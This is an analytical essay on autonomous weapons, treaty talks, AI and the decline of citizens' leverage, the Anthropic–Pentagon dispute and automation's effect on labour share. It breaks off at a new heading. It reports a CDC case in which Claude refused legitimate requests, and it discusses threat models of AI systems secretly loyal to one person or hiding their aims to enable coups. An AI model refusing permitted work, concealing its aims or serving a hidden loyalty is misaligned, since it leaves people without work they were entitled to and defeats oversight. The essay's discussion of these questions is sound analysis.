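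Armenia's air defences were mostly old Soviet systems designed to shoot down jets. Azerbaijan sent unmanned biplanes over them as bait. When the Armenians fired, they gave away their positions, and drones destroyed the launchers. After that, Azerbaijan's TB2 drones could attack tanks, artillery and lorries with little danger of being shot down. Armenia had a few small drones but could not threaten Azerbaijani forces in the same way, and it accepted defeat after 44 days.

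Drones increased an advantage that money had already given Azerbaijan. It still lost about 2,900 soldiers, compared with about 3,800 on the Armenian side, and its infantry had to climb through the mountains to take the town of Shusha, whose capture decided the war. Some of Azerbaijan's success also came from surprise. The TB2 drone worked well for Ukraine in the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022, but became much less useful once Russia organised its air defences. A rich state may gain most from new weapons in the first few months, before an opponent adapts, but this can be long enough to win a war.

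### The first documented killings by autonomous drones

Nearly all the drones in these wars had a human pilot or a target that someone had chosen in advance. In 2021, a UN panel reported that drones capable of finding their own targets had pursued retreating fighters in Libya the year before, but did not say whether they had killed anyone. The first specific report of deaths came from Matthew Sparkes in *New Scientist* in June 2026. According to the summary of it in Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters towards the front line near Bakhmut in 2024, with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died.

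Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said that drones used in Ukraine cut their radio link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without anyone's approval. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. He is the only source for the claim, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy has a commercial reason to advertise what his drones can do, but the government also has a diplomatic reason to stay silent, because it officially denies using such weapons.

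There is more physical evidence for the second case. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. *The New York Times* investigated the attack, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises its findings. The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia minicomputers in the wreckage, but no antennas for an operator to steer it by. The computer was not encrypted, so they could also examine images of the terrain along the route and code that showed which kinds of target the drone was trained to recognise.

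An operator had apparently programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it would choose its own final target, such as a propane tank. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near civilians sheltering there. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who have an interest in publicising Russian attacks on civilians. But reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, and a drone with a camera and no antenna is hard to explain unless it was steering itself.

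In both cases, it is unclear how much the machine decided. In Zaporizhzhia, a person picked the petrol station and the drone picked the tank. Under the US definitions, this could be a semi-autonomous attack if the tanks count as a group of targets that the operator selected. The case near Bakhmut fits the definition of an autonomous weapon better because people selected only an area, but the evidence for it is weaker.

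In Zaporizhzhia, Russia has been testing autonomous drones with no radio link since May 2026, and Ukraine is running similar tests in Crimea, Meduza reports. Jamming, one of the cheapest defences against drones, does not work against them, so the defender has to shoot each one down. This makes cheap interceptors even more important. The drones themselves cost little, since they can be made from a light airframe and a mail-order computer, so they will not stay limited to large armies for long.

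### Votes at the United Nations

Weak states could also protect themselves by agreeing on rules that bind strong ones. In November 2025, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The General Assembly adopted the final text, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), on 1 December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

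The resolution lists several dangers, including an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups. In it, the General Assembly asks the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to finish working out what an agreement should contain, so that one can be negotiated later. Each state has one vote in the Assembly, so small countries can easily outvote large ones, but its resolutions on such matters are not binding.

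The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can produce binding law, and has done so for blinding lasers and some other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Burkhalter reports in *Will killer robots be banned after a conference in Geneva?* that a group of experts from these states agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons and some basic principles in September 2026. Two months later, the members met in Geneva for a review conference, which is held only every five years.

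### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a binding agreement.

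The wording weakened over the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), published by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night, supporters of a treaty offered a text with both binding and non-binding parts. By about two in the morning, they had reduced this to an agreement to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

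The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text. States will decide whether it should be binding only after that, according to Jurist, a legal news service. Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had joined the UN in August in appealing for binding rules, regretted it. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology is moving faster than diplomacy.

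### Reasons for and against binding rules

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient, as The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. The laws of war already forbid attacks that target civilians or cause them excessive harm, whatever the weapon. A commander who launches a drone remains responsible for what it does. Russia adds that any agreement must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States prefers voluntary standards. In 2025 it also voted against a separate UN resolution on military AI, saying the resolution could lead towards a system of global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

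Another argument for voluntary standards is that an enemy might ignore a ban or get around it. Small Wars Journal gives this as a reason for the United States to promote shared rules on testing and accountability instead. Compliance with a ban would also be as hard to check as promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, so a country that obeyed the ban could lose to one that cheated.

Most governments at the conference replied that the laws of war were not written for machines that choose targets. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains that to convict someone of a war crime, a court normally has to show that they intended a particular attack. But the people who launched the drone at Zaporizhzhia chose a type of target and never saw the people it killed. Once a drone has lost contact, nobody can check what it detected, during the attack or afterwards. He wants states to have enforceable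 duties when they use unpredictable weapons, and the companies that build them to be liable too.

A case like Bakhmut shows this gap more clearly than the Zaporizhzhia attack does. A petrol station in a city is normally a civilian object, so sending a drone to blow up its tanks in Zaporizhzhia may well have been illegal before the drone made any decision. In a case like Bakhmut, if soldiers send drones into an area to attack everyone they find and the drones kill a farmer, the soldiers can say they expected only enemy troops there. A rule against using such weapons where civilians may be present would make the launch itself illegal, and a court would not need to know what the drone had detected.

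Self-interest also helps explain the positions. Without an agreement, states can keep developing these weapons, so the consensus rule favours the states that are ahead. Panama has the same formal veto as Russia, but Panama wants rules, and a veto can only block them.

The majority could write a treaty elsewhere, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still made mines less acceptable and reduced their use for many years, even by some countries outside it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave it because they feared a Russian attack. A ban on autonomous weapons could lose members sooner, because countries threatened by a stronger neighbour may see these weapons as their best hope of stopping an invasion.

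A treaty's scope would matter as much as its membership. A ban on all autonomous weapons could leave small countries that signed it without cheap defences, while great powers that didn't sign kept theirs. Stop Killer Robots is particularly concerned about autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty that banned only those weapons would still let a small country use autonomous interceptors, which attack other drones and put few civilians at risk.

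## What happens to citizens' power when rulers need fewer soldiers, police and officials

Autonomous weapons can help a small country hold off a larger one, but they also make its government less dependent on citizens who could refuse orders, desert or strike. How much this weakens citizens depends partly on how many supporters their ruler still needs.

### Winning coalitions and public goods

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out selectorate theory, which tries to explain why some rulers build schools and others enrich their friends. The selectorate is everyone who has at least a formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, it is roughly the voters needed to win an election, while in a military dictatorship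 it may be a few hundred officers.

Suppose a ruler can spend a budget of 1,000,000 either on clean water, which is worth 50 to each person in the country, or on payments split equally among the winning coalition. If the coalition has 100,000 members, each would get only 10, so they prefer the water. If it has 1,000 members, each would get 1,000, so they prefer the money. The ruler does better by paying supporters once the coalition falls below 20,000 members, because 1,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 50. In a country of 10 million people, the water would have been worth 500 million in total, so the country gives up 500 million for payments of 1 million.

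The ruler may not have to spend the whole budget. Suppose a rival would pick 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of 100,000. A member of the current coalition has a 1% chance of being picked, so the rival's promise of 1,000 each is worth only 10 on average. The rival would do better to promise clean water, which is worth 50 to each member. The ruler can beat this offer by paying each of the 1,000 members slightly more than 50, and keep almost 950,000.

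Automation would weaken citizens' power if it replaced people whose refusal could bring down the ruler. If a dictator depends on 100,000 soldiers, police and officials, and machines replace all but 1,000 of them, the dictator has much less reason to provide the public with clean water. In a democracy, machines don't reduce the number of votes a party needs. But presidents who lose elections have to leave partly because soldiers and officials will not help them stay in office. In a democracy, automation would therefore matter most if a leader tried to break the rules.

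Rulers also have a financial reason to look after people outside their coalition. If clean water kept workers healthy and raised tax revenue by 1.2 million, even a ruler with ten supporters would gain by providing it. This reason would disappear if machines did the work and generated the state's revenue.

The evidence for selectorate theory is mixed. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's data in 2008 and found that many of its results did not hold once they properly accounted for how democratic each country was. Large coalitions mostly occur in democracies, which differ from dictatorships in many other ways, such as having a free press. The theory gives a plausible reason why rulers who need fewer people would treat the rest worse, but it doesn't reliably predict how much worse.

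### When soldiers refuse to shoot

In February 1917, strikes and bread shortages brought huge crowds onto the streets of Petrograd, the Russian capital. Tsar Nicholas II ordered the city's garrison to end the disorder, and on the fourth day soldiers shot dozens of demonstrators. The next morning, men of the Volynsky Regiment who had fired on the crowd refused to fire again. They killed their commander and persuaded neighbouring regiments to join them, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had mutinied. Nicholas sent troops from the front, but they never retook the city. His generals advised him to abdicate, and he did, three days after the mutiny began.

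The demonstrators could not remove the Tsar until soldiers mutinied. They mutinied partly because many were recent conscripts who had more in common with the crowd than with their officers, and partly because they were afraid of being sent to the front. Robots in the soldiers' place would have had neither reason to mutiny.

Refusing orders protects citizens only when the ruler cannot quickly replace the people who refuse, so one refusal is often not enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters occupying Tiananmen Square. The government imprisoned him and found other officers to command his troops, and the army killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more.

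An illegal order is harder to carry out when it depends on many people who decide separately. Suppose a ruler needs ten units to obey, and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰). If the units are machines running identical software, they will probably all obey or all refuse, so the ruler's chance of success is close to 90%. Soldiers influence each other too, but in Petrograd this helped the mutiny spread.

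### Mass armies, votes and taxes

If soldiers' cooperation gives citizens power, people should have gained rights when governments needed very large armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied when and why governments came to need such armies, using data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Before railways, armies had to find most of their food on the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After railways first played a major part in a war, in 1859, great powers had substantially larger armies, and mobilising a tenth of the population became feasible.

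The trend reversed after about 1970, when precise long-range weapons made huge armies less useful. Countries mobilised a larger share of their people if they had more kilometres of railway, and a smaller share if they had cruise missiles. The railway result is more convincing because governments rarely built extra track because they expected war, whereas countries that already wanted smaller armies may have been more likely to buy missiles.

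Many historians date mass warfare to the French Revolution, and Eloranta and Hoffman write in *Cliometric Approaches to War* that the conflicts of that period changed the nature of warfare. But Onorato and colleagues found little sign of a general jump in mobilisation after 1789. They think nationalism may have made people willing to fight but had a large effect only after railways made large armies practical. If they are right, citizens' military importance depends heavily on technology, and a new technology can reduce it.

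#### The conscription of wealth

In a 2012 article on inheritance taxes since 1816, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raised their top rates sharply when they mobilised for mass wars, while extending the right to vote made little difference. Income taxes changed in a similar way, with the top rate in the United States rising from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918.

They explain this with a fairness argument that was popular at the time: if the state conscripted poor men to fight while factory owners made money from the war, it should also "conscript" wealth. This differs from selectorate theory, in which soldiers win concessions because they could refuse to fight. Under either explanation, citizens would have a weaker case for taxing the rich during a war fought by machines.

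In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel identifies mass warfare as one of four forces that have greatly reduced inequality, along with revolution, state collapse and plague. In Japan, the richest 1%'s share of all income fell from about 20% in 1938 to about 6% in 1945. Bombing, inflation and strict government controls caused much of this fall, and would have hurt the rich even if Japanese soldiers had had no bargaining power. A war between robot armies might destroy fortunes in the same way.

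#### Evidence on the right to vote

In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. About 40% of men could not vote before the war, and excluding men who had fought was hard to justify. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War, after campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

Other cases fit less well. France gave almost all men the vote in 1848, before railways made mass armies possible. Black Americans fought in both world wars, but southern states stopped most of them from voting until the 1960s. Sweden fought in neither war, yet extended the vote and became one of the most equal countries in the world. Scheidel replies that Sweden also armed heavily because it feared an invasion. The two world wars coincided with strong trade unions and widespread fear of communism, so the effect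 of mass armies is hard to isolate.

Another explanation, from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, is that elites extended the vote because they feared revolution. On this view, citizens owed their rights more to their ability to riot and strike than to their service as soldiers. Machines that replaced police could weaken the threat of revolution too, so this explanation offers little reassurance about automation.

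The decline of mass armies is a better reason for optimism. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France stopped calling up young men in 2001, but neither country took away anyone's right to vote. Taxes on the rich did fall, with the top US income tax rate dropping from 70% in 1980 to 28% in 1988, but politicians had many other reasons to cut it. Democracy can evidently survive when governments need far fewer soldiers. But these governments still needed millions of workers and officials, and their remaining soldiers were human.

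### Coups with fewer accomplices

Someone who wants to seize power illegally has to persuade other people to help, and every person they ask may report them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in established democracies. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts in areas such as strategy and weapons development, and can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. This is far beyond today's systems, but according to the paper, many researchers think it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

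The first of three risks is that AI systems could be openly loyal to a leader instead of to the law. This could happen without anyone plotting it. During a crisis, for example, a military might rush to deploy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority when they conflict. If the leader later wanted to break the law, the robots would obey.

MacAskill also warns that a system could be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. Researchers have already trained AI models to hide their aims, but Forethought says this deception is basic and easy to discover. Inserting a secret loyalty into a major AI system currently takes a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably notice, but if AI did most of the development, a chief executive might be able to do it without human help.

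The remaining risk is that a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Companies already use new models internally before releasing them, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company could accumulate power this way without outsiders noticing. A lead of a few months matters much more if AI is improving very quickly.

Automating even part of an army could be dangerous. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for some coups, when the rest of the army did not intervene. But robot battalions would need to patrol streets and hold buildings, and in Ukraine people still hold most of the trenches. Forethought's scenario probably depends more on progress in robotics than in software.

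Potential accomplices in a coup would also have a new reason to refuse. Officers who help with an ordinary coup can expect rewards because the new ruler still needs them, but Forethought notes that AI could later replace even loyal supporters. A general who understood this would have little to gain from helping one person take control of a machine army.

### Losing influence without a coup

Citizens could also lose power without anyone trying to seize it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve people partly because of elections and partly because they need people's taxes, labour and obedience. As AI replaces workers, soldiers and officials, a government might still hold elections but have less to fear from ignoring the public between them.

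Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate. AI officials would cost less, work at night and take no bribes, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might enjoy less crime and better public services as a result, while having less and less influence. They call this relative disempowerment. They call a more extreme outcome absolute disempowerment, in which people also lose basic freedoms and may struggle to meet their needs.

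Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than taxes on their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less need to bargain with everyone else. Qatar comes close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. Its citizens are among the richest in the world, but they have little say in how the emir governs.

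But oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. In a 2011 study of long-run data, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. This suggests that democracies with strong institutions might survive if AI companies replaced workers as the main source of tax revenue. The comparison is limited, though, because Norway's oil-funded government still needs Norwegians to teach, collect taxes and enforce the law, and AI could take over those jobs as well.

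Kulveit and colleagues recognise that people might notice the danger and vote to stop it. They doubt this would be enough, because companies that profit from AI would lobby against limits and every country would worry about falling behind. They admit that nobody has a plausible, concrete plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. They argue from incentives and do not show that AI has already made any government less responsive to its citizens.

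### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of AI's effect on political control come from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local governments there buy facial-recognition AI in response to unrest, and whether the technology reduces unrest. According to ScienceBlog, the study used records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

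Researchers found that local police agencies bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, mostly in the following quarter. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, which provide the images the software analyses. This suggests that the police were trying to improve surveillance, not just spending money to look active.

Testing whether facial-recognition AI reduced unrest was harder, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared how much unrest followed weather that usually led to it. The weather had a smaller effect in places that had already bought more facial-recognition AI for the police. AI bought by other parts of government made no such difference.

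Police agencies that bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer people, and a larger share of their staff worked in skilled desk jobs. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of a government needing fewer people to control its citizens. The software makes police more effective, but it only identifies faces. People still decide whom to arrest and make the arrests, so they can still refuse.

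The purchases also helped the AI industry. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. These included commercial products as well as government ones. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so one government's spending on control may make similar tools available to other governments.

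These results warrant caution. The records of unrest come from news reports, so a local government that got better at suppressing news would seem to have fewer protests. Beraja and colleagues also say they do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI. The Communist Party controlled protests long before it had facial recognition, and it still employs very many police, censors and neighbourhood officials.

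### Engineers, suppliers and citizens' own AI

The engineers behind an automated army could still refuse to work on it. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other companies. Such a refusal takes effect much more slowly than a mutiny, because robot soldiers could keep shooting during a technicians' strike until they needed repairs.

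Irreplaceable engineers would have more power. In the example of the ruler with 1,000 supporters, the ruler could pay them slightly more than 50 each because a rival would probably choose other people. If those supporters were the only engineers who could run the army, any rival would need them too, so they could believe a rival's promise of 1,000 each, and the ruler would have to match it. The engineers would become rich, but everyone else would still have no clean water. A ruler's dependence on a small group protects the public only if that group uses its position on the public's behalf.

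Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers, so that one company's secret loyalties could not compromise the whole army. This would protect a government from its suppliers more than it would protect citizens from their government, because a leader whose orders one company refused to support could turn to another. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. For example, a country could divide control among separate commanders, as many already do with their armed forces.

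AI agents could also help small groups of citizens organise protests, search thousands of pages of government contracts for corruption or prepare lawsuits they could not otherwise afford. And extensive surveillance does not always prevent protest. In late November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police reportedly used phone data and facial recognition to find some of the protesters afterwards. The protests may not have been decisive, because the restrictions were also failing to stop the virus and hurting the economy.

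Organising better gives citizens less power once machines do the work that people could refuse to do. Tools that help citizens organise are therefore most useful before that happens, or where courts and elections still work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI systems could also refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers do. In 2026, the US government and the AI company Anthropic fought publicly over a related issue, whether a supplier may limit how the military uses its AI. Most details of the dispute come from an August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which uses the Pentagon's new name.

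US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", excluding it from military contracts, or might use emergency powers to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

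Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. The company accepted that the government makes military decisions, said it had never objected to a particular operation, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

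The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a company should not add its own limits. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had expected the military to call it in real time for permission to make an exception. He also worried that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It still wanted the right to do so, perhaps because it did not want a supplier to decide the matter.

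Supporters of the Pentagon also raise a concern about democracy. If the army depended on one company's AI, and that company could forbid particular missions, its executives would have a great deal of power, and voters could not remove them as they can a president. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces uncertainty if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

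#### Two courts, two answers

In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not change it or shut it down after delivery. Anthropic's restrictions were only terms in a contract. Lin also thought it inconsistent that officials had called the company a threat while continuing to negotiate with it.

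In September, Anthropic lost a separate case in Washington over a designation under a different law. Two of the three appeals judges held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that both judges had emphasised at a hearing in May that AI is unpredictable. Anthropic had cited the same unpredictability as a reason to keep Claude out of autonomous weapons.

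In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Neither case is about whether the military must accept a supplier's limits. Even when ruling for Anthropic, Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another company. Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. A company that refuses can therefore delay a government and draw public attention, but it cannot stop a government that has other suppliers.

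#### Training AI to refuse unlawful orders

This dispute was about a company's refusal to sign a contract, not an AI system's refusal to follow an order. The court record does mention that Claude had declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US public health agency, in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Those refusals obstructed legitimate work, and that risk is one reason a military might not want an AI system to refuse anything.

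Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, but acknowledges that this is difficult. An AI system may not have enough information to tell whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires. A leader could also invent a convincing legal justification. If the system is too willing to refuse, soldiers may die because it misunderstood a lawful order.

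Human soldiers face the same difficulties, and many armies deal with them by requiring soldiers to disobey only orders that are clearly illegal. A similar rule for AI could cover a few obvious cases, such as an order to attack peaceful protesters. If a legislature wrote the rule and applied it to every supplier, the Pentagon could no longer object that company executives had chosen the limits, and a leader could not avoid the rule by switching companies.

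Such a rule would still need protection from the leader it is meant to restrain. A government that controls an AI model's parameters may be able to train away its refusals quickly and in secret, which Nicholas II could not do with the Volynsky Regiment. Someone outside the chain of command, such as a court or a legislative committee, would need the right to test the version the military uses and to retest it after every update.

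## How income moves from workers to owners when agents do the work

Companies, like governments, may need fewer people as AI agents take over more of their work. Economists track the effect on incomes with the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and company shares.

A fall in the labour share matters because capital is distributed much less equally than wages. In the United States, the poorest half of households hold less than 3% of all wealth and the richest tenth hold 59%, according to *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026).

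### A simple task model

Suppose an economy's output requires ten tasks, and buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each. If people do six of the tasks and machines do four, workers receive 60% of all income and the machines' owners receive 40%. The labour share equals the fraction of tasks that people still do.

AI agents then take over three more tasks, and output doubles from 1 to 2. People now do only 0.3 of the tasks, so total wages are 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, the same as before. Owners' income rises from 0.4 to 1.4. Workers can buy as much as they used to, but owners together now earn more than twice as much as workers, up from two thirds as much.

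Wages stay the same only because output doubles when the fraction of tasks that workers do halves. If output rose only to 1.5, wages would fall to 0.45.

| Case | Labour share | Output | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Agents take three tasks, output doubles | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Agents take three tasks, output rises by half | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
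| Output doubles, buyers spend 60% on the tasks left to people | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The model assumes that competition makes firms pay for labour and machines according to what each adds to output, that people who lose one task find work in another, and that workers own no capital. It also assumes the growth in output. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses a more detailed model of this kind, in which each task goes to labour or capital, whichever is more efficient. In that model too, the labour share falls steadily as automation spreads and reaches zero when machines do everything.

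The most important assumption is that buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each task. Suppose AI makes it almost free to diagnose illnesses and plan operations, but only human surgeons can operate. More patients will want surgery, and surgeons can charge more. In the last row of the table, buyers end up spending 60% of their money on the three tasks left to people, so the labour share stays at 0.6 and wages double. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out that live music becomes more expensive as factories become more productive, because a string quartet still needs four players.

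### What happens if machines can do everything

The Baumol effect protects workers only while some valuable tasks need them. In their widely discussed essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider what happens when no valuable tasks need workers. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate over time because rich people save more and get better returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but will be right once AI can replace all labour.

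Their reasoning depends on how much each machine earns as the number of machines grows. Suppose owners have 100 machines that each earn 10 a year, or 1,000 in total. If there aren't enough workers to run more machines, doubling the number might cut each one's earnings to 4, so owners' total income would fall to 800 and the scarce workers would earn more. If machines can run themselves, each might still earn 8, and owners' income would rise to 1,600. Economists call capital and labour gross complements in the first case and gross substitutes in the second. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports the view that they have been complements, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel expect advanced robots and AI to make them substitutes, after which almost all income would go to owners.

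The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the US, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth were equally productive, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75, compared with the highest ever recorded for a country, 0.63 in South Africa in 2014. US income inequality could rise even further, because poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. The coefficient for publicly traded shares, which would gain more, is above 0.9.

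#### Whether the labour share would reach zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise owners' share of income, but objects that a rise to 70% is very different from a rise to 100%. For the labour share to approach zero while workers still earn something, capital must grow faster than wages forever. People will add machines only while the return covers wear and obsolescence and rewards them for waiting.

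If savers want a 4% annual return and machines lose 10% of their value each year, a machine has to earn 14% of its price annually. If rapid progress means that AI chips lose 40% of their value each year, they have to earn 44%. The same progress that lets machines replace workers could therefore stop owners from accumulating machines without limit. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share of income would fall to zero, but it is less reassuring about inequality, since a labour share of 30% would still be far below anything the United States has recorded.

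Albrecht describes a second way the labour share could fall to zero, in which machines become perfect substitutes for people and labour becomes worthless. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, shows that perfect substitution need not make labour worthless. In his model, AI can do all work if it has enough compute, but compute remains scarce, so a worker is still worth the compute needed to replace them. The labour share goes to zero only because compute grows without limit while the number of people does not.

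Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, at least alongside people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but its pay cannot exceed the cost of automating it. Once AI can do everything, the labour share is at most

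human compute ÷ (human compute + machine compute),

where human compute is the amount of compute needed to replicate everyone's work. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain, machine compute would have to grow between 80,000 and 8 million times to match 8 billion people. If it doubled every year, this would take roughly 16 to 23 years. These figures are very rough, but they show that the labour share could stay high for a long time after AI learned to do every job.

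#### Whether wages would fall

In Restrepo's model, total wages end up no lower than before AI, even as labour's share of income disappears. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up an economy without AI and producing as they used to. This argument assumes that the group doesn't need any resources that the AI economy also uses. If data centres bid up the price of land and energy, the group might be unable to afford its old way of life, though Restrepo thinks AI would also help expand the supply of such resources.

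Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a more pessimistic result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where tasks differ in complexity and the simpler ones are automated first. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Wages can also fall before then if automation spreads faster than capital accumulates and displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks.

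These results can be reconciled because they use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages after full automation with wages before computers existed, whereas wages in Korinek and Suh's model collapse from a peak reached when people were still needed for a few very valuable tasks. Restrepo also finds that a group's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns the last of the group's tasks. Workers could therefore be better off than their grandparents but much worse off than they were five years earlier.

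#### Goods that only people can provide

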